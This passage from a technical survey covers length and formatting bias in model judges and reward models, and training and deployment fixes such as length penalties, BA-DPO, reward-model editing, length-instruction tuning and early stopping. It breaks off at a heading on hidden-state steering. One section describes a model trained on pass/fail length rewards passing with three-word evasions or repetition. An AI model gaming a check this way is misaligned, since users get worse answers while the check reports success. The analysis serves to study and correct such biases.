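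Hu and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Borisov and colleagues, divide a model judge's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which does. Information mass uses conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is in its context. Repeating a sentence makes an answer longer but adds less entropy than a new fact would. Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win mainly because they have more information mass.

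This partly supports the objection, because it suggests that judges respond to added material and not just to word count. But entropy does not measure truth or usefulness. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrongly told a YapBench user that Pluto is wider than Mercury, the remark would have increased the answer's information mass. A judge that rewards information mass can therefore still prefer an answer full of irrelevant or false details.

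AdapAlpaca is a variant of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Neither answer can then win by being longer, and the tester doesn't have to assume a particular formula for the effect of length. The answer that says more of value in the same space should still win. However, the comparison can't show whether the answer should have been that long. For example, two 300-word replies to a request for the capital of Australia could be rated equally good even though both are too long.

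A careful tester will therefore publish the win rate with and without length control. If a model leads on both, as ChatGPT-4o did in the 2024 Arena data, its lead doesn't depend on whether length is controlled. If it leads on only one, as Grok-2 mini did over Claude 3 Opus, the result depends on how much of the extra length was useful, which someone has to judge by reading a sample of the answers.

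### When the prompt asks for a length or format

Style control wrongly treats differences in style as a distraction when the user has asked for a particular style. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 1,000 words, and one model writes 1,050 while the other writes 400. If the first model wins, part of the win is rightly due to length, but a correction with one length coefficient for all prompts would discount that part. If the prompt asks for under 50 words and the shorter answer wins for obeying, the same correction attributes the win to better content, because it assumes that shorter answers are at a disadvantage.

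A tester can avoid this by separating the two questions. A program first checks which answers follow the length or format instruction, and raters then compare the content of the answers that passed. The tester should also report the share that failed, because otherwise a model that rarely follows the instruction could look good based on the few answers that passed. The statistical correction is still useful for prompts with no style instruction. It can show that a model ranks highly partly because its answers are wordy by default, but not how readily the model would write shorter ones when told to.

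Counterfactual pairs can test whether a judge takes account of a formatting instruction. The tester shows the judge the same two answers, one with a list and one in prose, first with an ordinary question and then with "do not use lists" added. If the judge chooses the list in 80 of 100 pairs without the ban and in 30 with it, the ban changed many of its choices, but the judge still preferred the answer that broke the ban in those 30 pairs. Such a judge would give misleading scores in a test of formatting instructions, even if it agreed well with people on ordinary questions. This experiment tests only the judge, so measuring the ban's effect on the assistant that writes the answers also requires that assistant's answers with and without the ban.

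## Training a model to take its length and format from the instruction

When an assistant seems to write too much, it may have either of two problems. Training may have rewarded length regardless of content, so that the model pads its answers to ordinary questions. Or the model may fail to adjust when a user asks for 50 words, or for 1,000. Reducing the padding doesn't necessarily make the model better at following length instructions, and some ways of reducing it make the model worse at following them.

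### What a flat penalty does

The simplest cure for padding subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

adjusted reward = reward − α × length

Suppose the length penalty α is 0.001 points per token, and a reward model gives 2.0 points to a 650-token answer and 1.7 to a 260-token answer. The adjusted scores are 1.35 and 1.44, so training favours the shorter answer. That is an improvement if the longer answer was padded. But if the prompt asked for at least 400 words, only the longer answer followed the instruction, and the penalty trains the model to ignore it. The penalty is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the prompt. A model trained this way may keep to maximum lengths more often, but only because all its answers have become shorter.

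In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty of this size while training two Llama models with PPO. On IFEval, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65.5%, compared with 72.8% for the baseline. The other model, which had previously had only supervised fine-tuning, scored 46.2%, compared with 44.9% for its baseline. The penalty also lowered the Instruct model's scores by about eight points on school mathematics and seven on general knowledge. It therefore seems to have damaged that model broadly, so worse performance on length instructions can't alone explain the lower IFEval score.

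A flat length penalty usually shortens answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) had reward models label preference pairs for DPO, with and without a penalty per character. In all four combinations of assistant and reward model, the penalty cut the assistant's answers by 17% to 28%, lowered the raw win rate on AlpacaEval and raised the length-controlled win rate. However, *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports only limited shortening from a penalty in repeated rounds of DPO. The same penalty weight α can have a large or small effect depending on how widely a reward model's scores are spread, so a developer can't simply copy a value from another project.

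These win rates do not measure whether the model still adjusts the length of its responses when asked. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, only three of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts contain an explicit length constraint.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

A developer can train the reward model to keep length out of its score instead of choosing a penalty by hand. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes one head as tracking length and the other as tracking quality. Training penalises correlation between the quality score and length, and the developer then uses only the quality head to train the assistant.

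Zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer thorough answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail. Even an unbiased reward model would therefore give scores that correlate somewhat with length.

A correlation penalty can also miss relationships that aren't straight lines. If a reward model favoured medium-length answers over both short and long ones, the correlation could be zero while length still had a strong effect. Li and colleagues' method, called DIR, uses mutual information instead, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another whatever the shape of the relationship. A small second network looks at the reward model's hidden states for two answers and tries to tell which answer is longer. The reward model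 then trains on

loss = preference loss + λ × information about length

where the last term estimates how much the hidden states reveal to the second network, and λ sets how much this counts against predicting the raters' choices.

DIR only modestly reduced the correlation between the reward model's scores and length. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, yet an ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. DIR lowered it to 0.468, the lowest among the methods they compared.

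The assistants trained with DIR did better than this suggests. The table gives IFEval scores in percent for the same two models. ALBM is an earlier method that penalises correlation.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.8 | 44.9 |
| Flat penalty | 65.5 | 46.2 |
| ALBM | 73.6 | 46.2 |
| DIR | 78.0 | 52.3 |

The Instruct model's answers also became shorter, averaging 679 tokens with DIR and 754 with the baseline, so a model can give shorter answers and still follow instructions better. But IFEval covers many constraints besides length, and a small change in the reward model's correlation does not obviously explain a five-point gain. Separate scores for minimum, maximum and exact lengths would show whether the model had become better at following length instructions.

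Li and colleagues also tested DIR on formatting, using a setup from *From Lists to Emojis*. They describe adding 0.7% of pairs biased towards bold and 1.4% biased towards lists to about 71,600 ordinary pairs. A standard reward model then preferred bold in 89.0% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%.

Li and colleagues may not have measured the first two figures on the new mixture. Both are identical to Zhang and colleagues' results for a reward model trained on their full data, and the figures for a second comparison model match as well. The figure for bold is close to Zhang and colleagues' own result for 0.7% of biased pairs, but the figure for lists is less certain. DIR's accuracy on RewardBench, another test of reward models, rose in three of four categories and fell from 98.3% to 93.0% in the other.

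### Corrections inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the correction has to go into its training formula. DPO treats the assistant itself as a kind of reward model. An answer's implicit reward is β × ln(p / p_ref), where β is a constant and p and p_ref are the probabilities the assistant gives the answer now and gave it before DPO. Training raises σ(u), where u is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula.

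R-DPO, from 2024, adds the difference in length, measured in tokens:

σ(u + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

When the longer answer won, the added term already accounts for part of the result, so the assistant has less to learn from that pair than from one where the shorter answer won.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. SamPO, also from 2024, randomly samples the longer answer's tokens so that both answers contribute the same number of terms.

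BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, replaces R-DPO's fixed α with a bias that it estimates from the ratings. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, have the developer declare a feature, such as being much longer than the other answer. The formula becomes

σ(u + θ × (d of preferred − d of rejected))

Here d is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ measures how strongly raters favour the feature. Training adjusts θ and the assistant together. If both answers have the feature or neither does, the extra term is zero and the loss for that pair is the same as in ordinary DPO.

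The update from each pair is proportional to a weight, which is 1 minus the probability in the formula. At the start of training u is 0, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If θ is 0.8, a win by the longer answer has a weight of 0.31 and a win by the shorter answer has a weight of 0.69. In the data described below, the longer answer won 73% of the relevant comparisons. The net push towards length is therefore 0.73 × 0.31 − 0.27 × 0.69, or about 0.04, compared with 0.23 under ordinary DPO. At a θ of 0.99, the net push would be zero.

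### BA-DPO on real ratings of length

Ferrara and colleagues took their test data from MultiPref, a public collection that records which rater made each choice. After dropping ties, they had 30,847 judgments by 227 raters. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. They trained Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B three times with each method and averaged the results on 300 new prompts. The reference is the model before DPO.

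| Method | Qwen, tokens | Qwen, gap | Llama, tokens | Llama, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| R-DPO (α = 0.005) | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

The gap is the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting raters' choices on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on the rest, with all pairs held back from training. A positive gap means the model has learned the raters' preference for length, and a negative gap means it leans towards short answers.

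DPO made Qwen's answers 96 tokens longer and Llama's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of that increase and most of the gap. It also removed about half of the increase in a smaller set of runs with Mistral 7B. R-DPO removed more of the added length, but its gap became negative. SamPO produced longer answers than DPO, clearly so with Qwen.

In an earlier set of runs with Qwen, DPO's implicit reward favored the answer that raters preferred in 64.0% of pairs that differed in length but only 52.1% of pairs that didn't, and guessing would give 50%. After BA-DPO, the figures were 52.6% and 51.6%. Removing the preference for length therefore left this small model with little ability to predict what raters liked.

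A single θ for all raters worked as well as a shared average with an adjustment for each rater. Fully separate values for each rater removed only 17% of the added length. Each of those values changes only when training reaches one of that rater's votes, so their average moves too slowly.

As in Chatbot Arena, it's impossible to tell from the votes how much of the preference for length is bias and how much is deserved. BA-DPO in effect treats the reference model's amount of the feature as correct, a choice that Ferrara and colleagues say can't be made from the labels. It therefore won't shorten a model that was already wordy before DPO.

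It is also unclear whether the shorter answers were as good. For Llama, an automatic judge gave DPO 6.52 points and BA-DPO 6.10, but the judge's scores for this model rose steadily with length, so length alone may explain the difference.

These experiments address padding but don't test requests for a particular length. Like style control, the formula discounts a win by the longer answer even when the user asked for a long one. A developer could avoid this by setting d to 0 for both answers whenever the prompt specifies a length, so those pairs keep their full weight.

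### When pressure on length moves to Markdown

Raters in MultiPref favoured Markdown almost as much as greater length. When only one answer contained Markdown, that answer won with log-odds of 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the longer answer. Yet DPO hardly changed how often the models used Markdown. After adjusting for length, the share of answers with Markdown went from 58.3% to 61.8% in Qwen, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and from 56.0% to 56.7% in Llama.

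One probable reason is that the data contained fewer relevant comparisons. The two answers differed in length by the required margin in 58.7% of judgments, but exactly one contained Markdown in 26.4%. The measure is also coarse, since an answer with one bold word counts the same as one full of headings and lists.

The preference remained in the implicit reward, where a developer who only counted formatted answers would have missed it. DPO produced a gap of about 0.07 for Markdown in both models. BA-DPO with Markdown as the declared feature reduced the gap to 0.004 in Qwen and by half in Llama.

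A strong length penalty did raise the use of Markdown. With α at 0.02, the value published by the developers of R-DPO, the method cut Qwen's answers to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference model's. The length-adjusted share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% for ordinary DPO in the same set of runs. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure on length had shifted to formatting. The exact share is uncertain because a model that averages 138 tokens writes few long answers, and the adjustment gives those few a lot of weight.

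The collapse in length follows from the formula. If an answer is 200 tokens longer than the one it is compared with, an α of 0.02 adds 4 to its log-odds, so length alone would make it win 98% of the time. Raters chose the longer answer in about 73% of such pairs. The assistant can match their choices only by giving long answers a much lower implicit reward, so it learns to prefer short ones. With an α of 0.005, the same difference adds 1, which gives a win rate of 73%, about the same as the raters' rate.

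An experiment with planted biases gives firmer evidence that correcting a bias in one feature can leave a bias in another. Ferrara and colleagues ended answers with made-up signatures and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured names associated with women and with Black Americans. When both gender and race were declared, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. When only gender was declared in Qwen, it removed 28% of the gender shift and almost none of the race shift. By analogy, a developer who corrects for length should measure lists, headings and bold type before and after.

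### Repairing a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model is expensive, so several teams have tried to edit its internal calculations while it scores answers. They have to check the edited model for bias both towards and against long answers, because newer reward models can have either.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often in either version. An older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, preferred the correct solution much more often when it was wordy, while several newer models preferred it less often. The newer models' developers had selected training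 data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. However, a model wrote the wordy versions, and if it introduced mistakes, part of the penalty for those versions was justified.

Their repair removes one direction from the reward model's last hidden state. They average the hidden states for wordy and for concise correct solutions and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new answer, the hidden state h becomes

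h − (p · h) p

so it no longer contains anything along that direction. The same operation can correct a bias either way. Across varied prompts, it lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.611 to 0.067 in the DeBERTa model, and raised it slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, in a newer model that had penalised length.

The repair slightly lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When Fein and colleagues used the repaired models to pick the best of 64 answers to each prompt, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for four of the five, and accuracy on mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They did not train an assistant on the repaired scores.

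Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, target formatting with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They made 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one with Markdown and one without, and found the ten features that responded to Markdown most strongly and consistently, including one that responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. SteerRM sets these ten features to zero and rebuilds the hidden state without them.

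RM-Bench has an Easy part, where the correct answer is usually better formatted, a Normal part, where the formatting is equal, and a Hard part, where the wrong answer is better formatted. Across six reward models, SteerRM raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on the Hard part and lowered it by 5.1 on the Easy part and 1.0 on the Normal part. A loss on the Easy part is expected when models rely less on formatting. But most of the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy remained, shrinking from about 42 points to 29.

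The ten features selected on one reward model can lower another's average score. Applying those selected on Skywork to Tülu 3's reward model raised its Hard score from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its Easy score from 91.9% to 54.2% and its average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Shinoda and colleagues propose CIRM, a method that targets five features at once: length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. It finds neurons (individual numbers inside the reward model) whose values rise or fall with one of these features, and holds each one at its median value. This changes less than 2% of the neurons. The table shows how Llama 3 8B Instruct performed on AlpacaEval after DPO on labels from two reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

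| Source of labels | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 47.5% | 37.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM, flat penalty | 40.2% | 44.5% | 1,571 |
| GRM, CIRM | 50.1% | 41.9% | 2,201 |
| FsfairX | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX, flat penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

CIRM improved both win rates here but left answer length almost unchanged. It also barely changed the effect of length on FsfairX's scores. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0% with CIRM and to 85.1% with the flat penalty. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on GRM's labels, CIRM lowered the raw win rate from 57.2% to 56.6% and the score on a second benchmark from 8.01 to 7.89, although they say the method involves no trade-offs.

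Edits of this kind could make a reward model worse at judging whether an answer follows formatting instructions. If the prompt asks for a bulleted list, the reward model has to detect bullets to judge compliance, but SteerRM suppresses such features regardless of the prompt. This problem wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures above, which come from general comparisons, but it would show up in the counterfactual pairs that test whether a judge takes a formatting instruction into account. After a successful edit, a list should score clearly higher than its prose version only when the prompt asks for bullet points.

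### Training on the instruction itself

The alternative to length penalties and separate reward heads is to state the desired length in the training prompts. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no single best length. For example, a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences from a voice assistant or several pages on a laptop. Penalties and separate reward heads assume that there is a right length, whereas a model that follows length instructions can serve both cases.

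The paper's method, Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), makes new preference pairs from old ones. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. LIFT adds the pair twice, each time with a limit at the start of the prompt:

- With a limit of 210 words, both answers comply, and the 200-word answer stays the preferred one.
- With a limit chosen at random between the two lengths, such as 150 words, only the shorter answer complies, so it becomes the preferred one.

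If the shorter answer was originally preferred, it stays preferred under both limits. The two answers don't change, so only the limit in the prompt can explain why the preference switches. Training then uses DPO on both the new and original pairs, so that the model also learns to answer prompts without a limit.

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* started with 3,200 pairs of answers, dropped 223 whose answers were within ten words of each other, and made 5,954 new pairs from the rest. The paper says that 1,083 of the new pairs reverse the original preference. By its own rule, the number should be 1,894, which is the number of pairs in which the longer answer had won. The shorter answer had won in the other 1,083.

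The paper reports that LIFT models exceeded length limits less often than ordinary models did, and won more comparisons under those limits. In one example, a LIFT version of Llama 3 8B answered a request for help with handwriting in 12, 31 and 70 words when the limits were 20, 40 and 80, and in 456 words when there was no limit.

LIFT doesn't address padding. The original pairs stay in the training data, and the longer answer was preferred in 1,894 of the 2,977 that differed enough in length. Every limit in the new pairs is a maximum, so the model gets no practice with minimums or exact lengths. Pairs with a minimum could be built the same way, by preferring the longer answer when the shorter one falls below the minimum.

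Response-conditioned reward models, proposed in 2025, apply a similar idea to the reward model. Besides ordinary comparisons between different answers to the same prompt, they learn from comparisons that keep the answer fixed and vary the length instruction. For example, a 150-word answer should score higher when the prompt asks for under 200 words than when it asks for under 100. Because the answer is the same both times, a general bias toward long answers can't help the reward model get this right. The reward model can thus learn what raters like from the ordinary comparisons and what a length instruction requires from the others.

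### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can train a model to follow length and format instructions without preference pairs, because a program checks whether each answer obeys the constraint. Minimum lengths, exact lengths and formats are as easy to include as maximum lengths, and raters' length preferences don't affect the score.

Rewarding a model only for meeting a length requirement may make its answers worse. If an answer scores 1 for staying within a 50-word limit and 0 for exceeding it, a useful 45-word explanation and a three-word evasion get the same score, and a very short answer is the safest way to pass. If the requirement is a minimum length, the model can pass by repeating itself.

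Developers can combine a bonus for following a length limit with a reward model's score for quality, but if the reward model favors longer answers, its score will work against the limit. Suppose it gives an 80-word answer 0.5 points more than a 45-word answer of equal quality. With a bonus of 0.3 for keeping to a 50-word limit, the longer answer still scores higher. With a bonus of 1, the shorter answer does. A smaller bonus would be enough with a less biased reward model, so removing the length bias also makes length instructions easier to teach.

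A model trained on the constraints in IFEval may improve on those but not on others. IFBench, from 2025, uses different types of constraints, so a developer can train on IFEval and test on IFBench. To detect a loss of quality, the developer should also have raters compare the content of passing answers from before and after training.

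## Changing the style of a deployed model without retraining

Most people who want to change a model's style can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions and settings, control when an answer ends, or edit the text afterwards. With an open model, they can also alter its hidden states while it generates text.

### Choosing the target

Whether a shorter, plainer style is better depends on the content and the medium. Someone cooking from a recipe needs numbered steps, and a comparison of four phones on five features is easier to read as a table. Paragraphs probably work better for someone deciding whether to leave a job, because the reasons depend on one another. A chat window turns Markdown into headings and bold type, while a plain-text email shows the asterisks.

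A longer answer can be a sensible guess when the prompt doesn't make clear how much the reader wants. In an example from the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off baked goods for Mother's Day. The recommended reply offers three versions and asks about the brand, while the bad reply is a single line that repeats the request. By the time the user asks to mention free shipping, their taste is no longer unknown, so the extra text isn't useful and the recommended reply is one finished tweet.

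### What developers prescribe

OpenAI's rules depend on whether a person or a program will read the answer. By default, the model should assume a person will read it, so it may ask clarifying questions, offer follow-up help and put code in a formatted block. If the developer supplies a JSON schema or asks for "just the code, with no formatting", the model should assume a program will read the output and should return exactly what the developer requested.

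OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks for an HTML form "with no markdown formatting". The right response is only the code, and it is wrong to open with "Sure!" and put the code in a Markdown code block. If the request doesn't include that phrase, the response with "Sure!" and the code block is right and the bare code is wrong.

This rule is a guideline, so both developers and users can override it under the order of authority in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*: Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. If the best answer doesn't fit a requested format, the model should normally give the best one that does. It may break the format when every answer the format allows would do harm. For example, a user might demand a yes or no on whether a private person's phone number starts with 5, and either answer could reveal something about the number.

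OpenAI's first draft of the Spec (2024) handled the same distinction with a setting called "interactive", which was on by default and made the model use Markdown and a chatty style. OpenAI revised the Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes list no change to the formatting rules, but both revisions include small edits that the notes leave out.

Anthropic used the system prompt for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, to tell the model to write reports and explanations in prose and to use lists only when the user asked for them. The prompt applied to Anthropic's own apps, not to the API.

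Models don't always follow such rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec in March 2026, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test also covers honesty and high-risk situations, so the scores don't measure how often the models follow the style rules.

OpenAI also changes the defaults of models already in use. In January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. In May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. If a developer had already told the model to be brief, the update could have made its answers too short.

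### Speech, where Markdown is always wrong

Listeners can't see headings or bold type. Speech software may read asterisks aloud or skip them, and a bulleted list without its bullets can sound like a series of fragments. A model writing for a voice assistant therefore shouldn't use Markdown. Prices, abbreviations and web addresses cause similar problems, and they show how far an instruction can correct a model's writing habits.

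In *Ready to Speak*, Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026) had Qwen3 4B work as a coffee-shop assistant and describe recipes. A program scored each answer from 1 to 5, deducting points for features such as symbols, abbreviations and badly formatted prices.

| Method | Coffee shop | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Task description only | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| Rules for speech added to the prompt | 4.00 | 4.32 |
| Model trained for speech | 4.65 | 4.51 |
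| Reference answers written for speech | 4.84 | 4.80 |

The rules closed about half of the gap to the reference answers for recipes but only a sixth for the coffee shop. The model wrote "$3.45" when asked the price of banana bread, with or without the rules. Fourteen people who listened to the coffee-shop answers gave the prompted model an average of 51 out of 100, the trained model 68 and the reference answers 95. This model has only 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might follow the rules better.

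The trained model answered the banana bread question with "three point forty-five dollars". The answer contains no symbols or abbreviations, so a program that looks for these would probably miss the error, but a customer would notice it. Testers should also listen to some of the answers.

### Instructions, descriptions and examples

The easiest change is to tell the model what you want. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) tested this on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 330 questions from public benchmarks. Their system message asked for a complete answer within about 200 words, with the most important information first and no repetition. It cut the number of tokens by 45.3% overall, with a 17.5% cut in Mistral 7B and a 68.4% cut in Qwen2.5 3B. The average score given by a model judge fell from 8.42 to 8.07 out of 10.

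A word limit can also make short answers longer. In a separate demonstration, Mistral's answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260 (roughly 200 words) when a word limit was added. The model was also using an early-stopping method, but that can only shorten an answer, so the instruction must have caused the increase. This is a single question, but it suggests a safer wording, such as "Use one or two sentences if that is enough, and never more than 200 words."

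A developer can describe the desired result instead of banning a feature, as Anthropic advises. "Write in connected paragraphs, as in a letter" excludes bullet points, numbered lists and bold labels, whereas "no bullet points" still allows numbered lists and bold labels, as with GPT-OSS-120B's numbered list in *Inverse IFEval*. A description can be vague, though, since some letters contain lists.

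Evidence that describing the desired style works better than banning unwanted features is harder to find. Freeburg's prose instruction asked for flowing paragraphs and also named the forbidden features, so we can't tell from its success which part worked. A developer can compare the two wordings by running each on the same prompts.

Examples of good answers show the model a style that may be hard to describe. They work because a language model tends to continue the patterns in its input, but this tendency is also their main risk. If every example is 40 words long, the model may write a 40-word answer to a question that needs 300. The examples should include a difficult question with a long answer and, if lists are sometimes appropriate, one answer that uses a list.

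### Making an instruction last

Chat software normally sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so an instruction from the first message is still in the input at the twentieth. The instruction can still lose its effect if the software drops or summarises old messages to save space, or if the model follows the pattern of its own recent answers. If the model slips into a list in its fourth answer, that list becomes an example for the fifth. Repeating the instruction every few turns, or keeping it in the system message, should help with both problems.

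OpenAI intends such instructions to last. In one example from the Spec, a frustrated user no longer wants to hear both sides of an issue. In the recommended reply, the assistant agrees to this for the rest of the conversation and mentions that the user can ask for the same in future ones.

A model can break a style instruction late in a conversation even if the instruction's effect hasn't weakened. If it obeys 95% of the time at every turn, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 turns without a lapse. To detect weakening, a tester should compare the failure rates in turns 1 to 5 and turns 16 to 20 across many conversations. The order of the questions should vary between conversations, because otherwise the later questions may be ones that suit lists better. Some conversations should have no style instruction, since the default itself may change as a conversation grows. Repeating the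 instruction every five turns in another set of conversations would show whether reminders are worth the extra tokens.

ChatGPT users can save custom instructions, which carry over to new conversations. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow a custom instruction not to use em dashes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*, ChatGPT had previously ignored such requests.

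OpenAI's own post was more cautious, describing ChatGPT as "better at not using em dashes" when custom instructions forbid them, as quoted in heise online's *Sam Altman*. The default didn't change. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that a request in an ordinary message may still fail.

Altman's post gives no compliance rate. Freeburg's em dash tests put the ban in the prompt, so they can't confirm or refute Altman's claim about custom instructions. Checking that claim would require asking ChatGPT the same questions in new conversations with and without the custom instruction, then counting the answers in each set that contain an em dash.

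### Settings for length

Some APIs have a verbosity setting. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in August 2025, with the levels low, medium and high. It saves developers from writing a length instruction, but the length still varies by question, and "low" may produce 50 words for one and 300 for another. Measuring each level on their own prompts shows developers what lengths to expect. The setting doesn't control formatting, so a short answer may still be a list. In ChatGPT, users can choose a base style and adjust features such as warmth and emoji in the Personalization menu.

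Two other settings are easy to confuse with verbosity. Reasoning effort affects how much the model reasons before it answers, which may or may not change the answer's length. A token limit cuts the answer off once it is reached, even in the middle of a word.

A provider can also change what a setting does. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and accidentally reduced Extended as well. It restored Extended on February 4. Anyone comparing two prompts during those weeks could have mistaken the change for an effect of the wording.

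### Stopping the answer early

Developers who run an open model themselves can make it more likely to stop as the answer gets longer. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. MinimalLM, the method in *Say Less, Mean Better*, raises the score of the end marker by

gate × uncertainty factor × 1.1 × progress × gap

The gap is the difference between the highest score of any token and the end marker's score. The uncertainty factor depends on how unsure the model is about the next token. Progress rises from 0 to 1 between two lengths based on the model's usual answers, which are 253 and 405 tokens in the paper's code example. After t tokens, it is

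progress = ((t − 253) / 152)^1.5

Suppose the gate and the uncertainty factor are both 1. At 329 tokens, halfway between the two lengths, progress is 0.35. The increase then covers 39% of the gap, so the model continues. At about 396 tokens, the increase covers the whole gap, and the model stops.

The gate prevents the answer from ending mid-thought. It is 1 when the text has reached a stopping point, such as the end of a sentence or a closed code block, and 0 otherwise. Alyosify and colleagues tested the parts separately and together, with 990 answers for each version.

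| Version | Tokens saved | Answers cut off | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
| Stopping only, no gate | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| Stopping only, with gate | 19.8% | 0.3% | 8.22 |
| Instruction and stopping, no gate | 50.8% | 17.3% | 7.83 |
| Full MinimalLM | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

Early stopping alone cut off more than half of the answers because it truncates what the model would have written without making it more concise. When asked for five examples of how politicians use the base rate fallacy, Mistral 7B normally wrote 618 tokens. With early stopping alone, it ended at 390 tokens, in the middle of the third example. The full method gave all five examples in 421 tokens because the instruction had led the model to plan a shorter answer.

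Most of the benefit came from the instruction. The full method saved another 2.3 percentage points of tokens and prevented cut-offs in 0.6% of answers (about six out of 990), while the judge's scores stayed almost the same. The full method was most worthwhile for Mistral 7B, which responded least to the instruction. It saved 17.5% of tokens with the instruction alone and 23.1% with the full method.

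The paper also reports savings of 62% in programming and 48% in science, but these come from a demonstration in which Mistral 7B answered one question per subject. The saving across all eight questions was 37%, compared with 23.1% for the same model on the main 330 questions, so the subject figures are illustrations rather than estimates of what a developer would save.

An answer can end with a complete sentence and still leave out information. The judge found missing information in 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers and 12.6% of the unchanged model's. The judge tended to overreport such gaps, and people who read 24 of MinimalLM's answers found none incomplete. But with only 24 answers, the true rate of incomplete answers could be as high as about 12%.

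Stopping without the gate damaged the answers but still passed the team's test of similarity to the old ones, because a truncated answer has the same wording as the original up to where it stops.

### Editing the answer afterwards

A program that edits the model's output can remove some features with certainty, whatever the model has learned. It can delete every emoji or replace every em dash with a comma, though the comma may incorrectly join two complete sentences. Removing Markdown, like counting it, requires a parser so that symbols in code stay intact. Removing a list's bullets still leaves separate items, which have to be rewritten to form a paragraph.

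A second model call can change the style of a deployed model's answers without retraining. Thonet and colleagues had Qwen3 4B rewrite its own answers for speech using PolyNorm, a method that includes a few examples in the prompt. The speech score rose from 3.84 to 4.92 across all the coffee shop data and from 3.86 to 4.88 across all the recipe data. Both final scores were higher than those of the model trained for speech. This suggests that the model could write "three dollars and forty-five cents" but didn't do it reliably while also answering the question. However, the examples in PolyNorm's prompt may explain part of the improvement.

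Rewriting raised the average time per answer from 1.6 to 3.4 seconds for the coffee shop and from 4.4 to 8.5 seconds for recipes. It also requires complete sentences, which delays the start of speech. Delay matters more in a spoken conversation than in a report that will be read later.

The rewriting model may also change the content. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to change only what the user or developer asked them to. In its example, a developer asks a model to add type annotations to code that seems to contain a bug, and to return only the code. The model should add the annotations and leave the apparent bug. A developer can check a rewriting step by having a program compare the numbers, names and links in the two versions, and by reading a sample for changes in meaning.

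### Steering the hidden states

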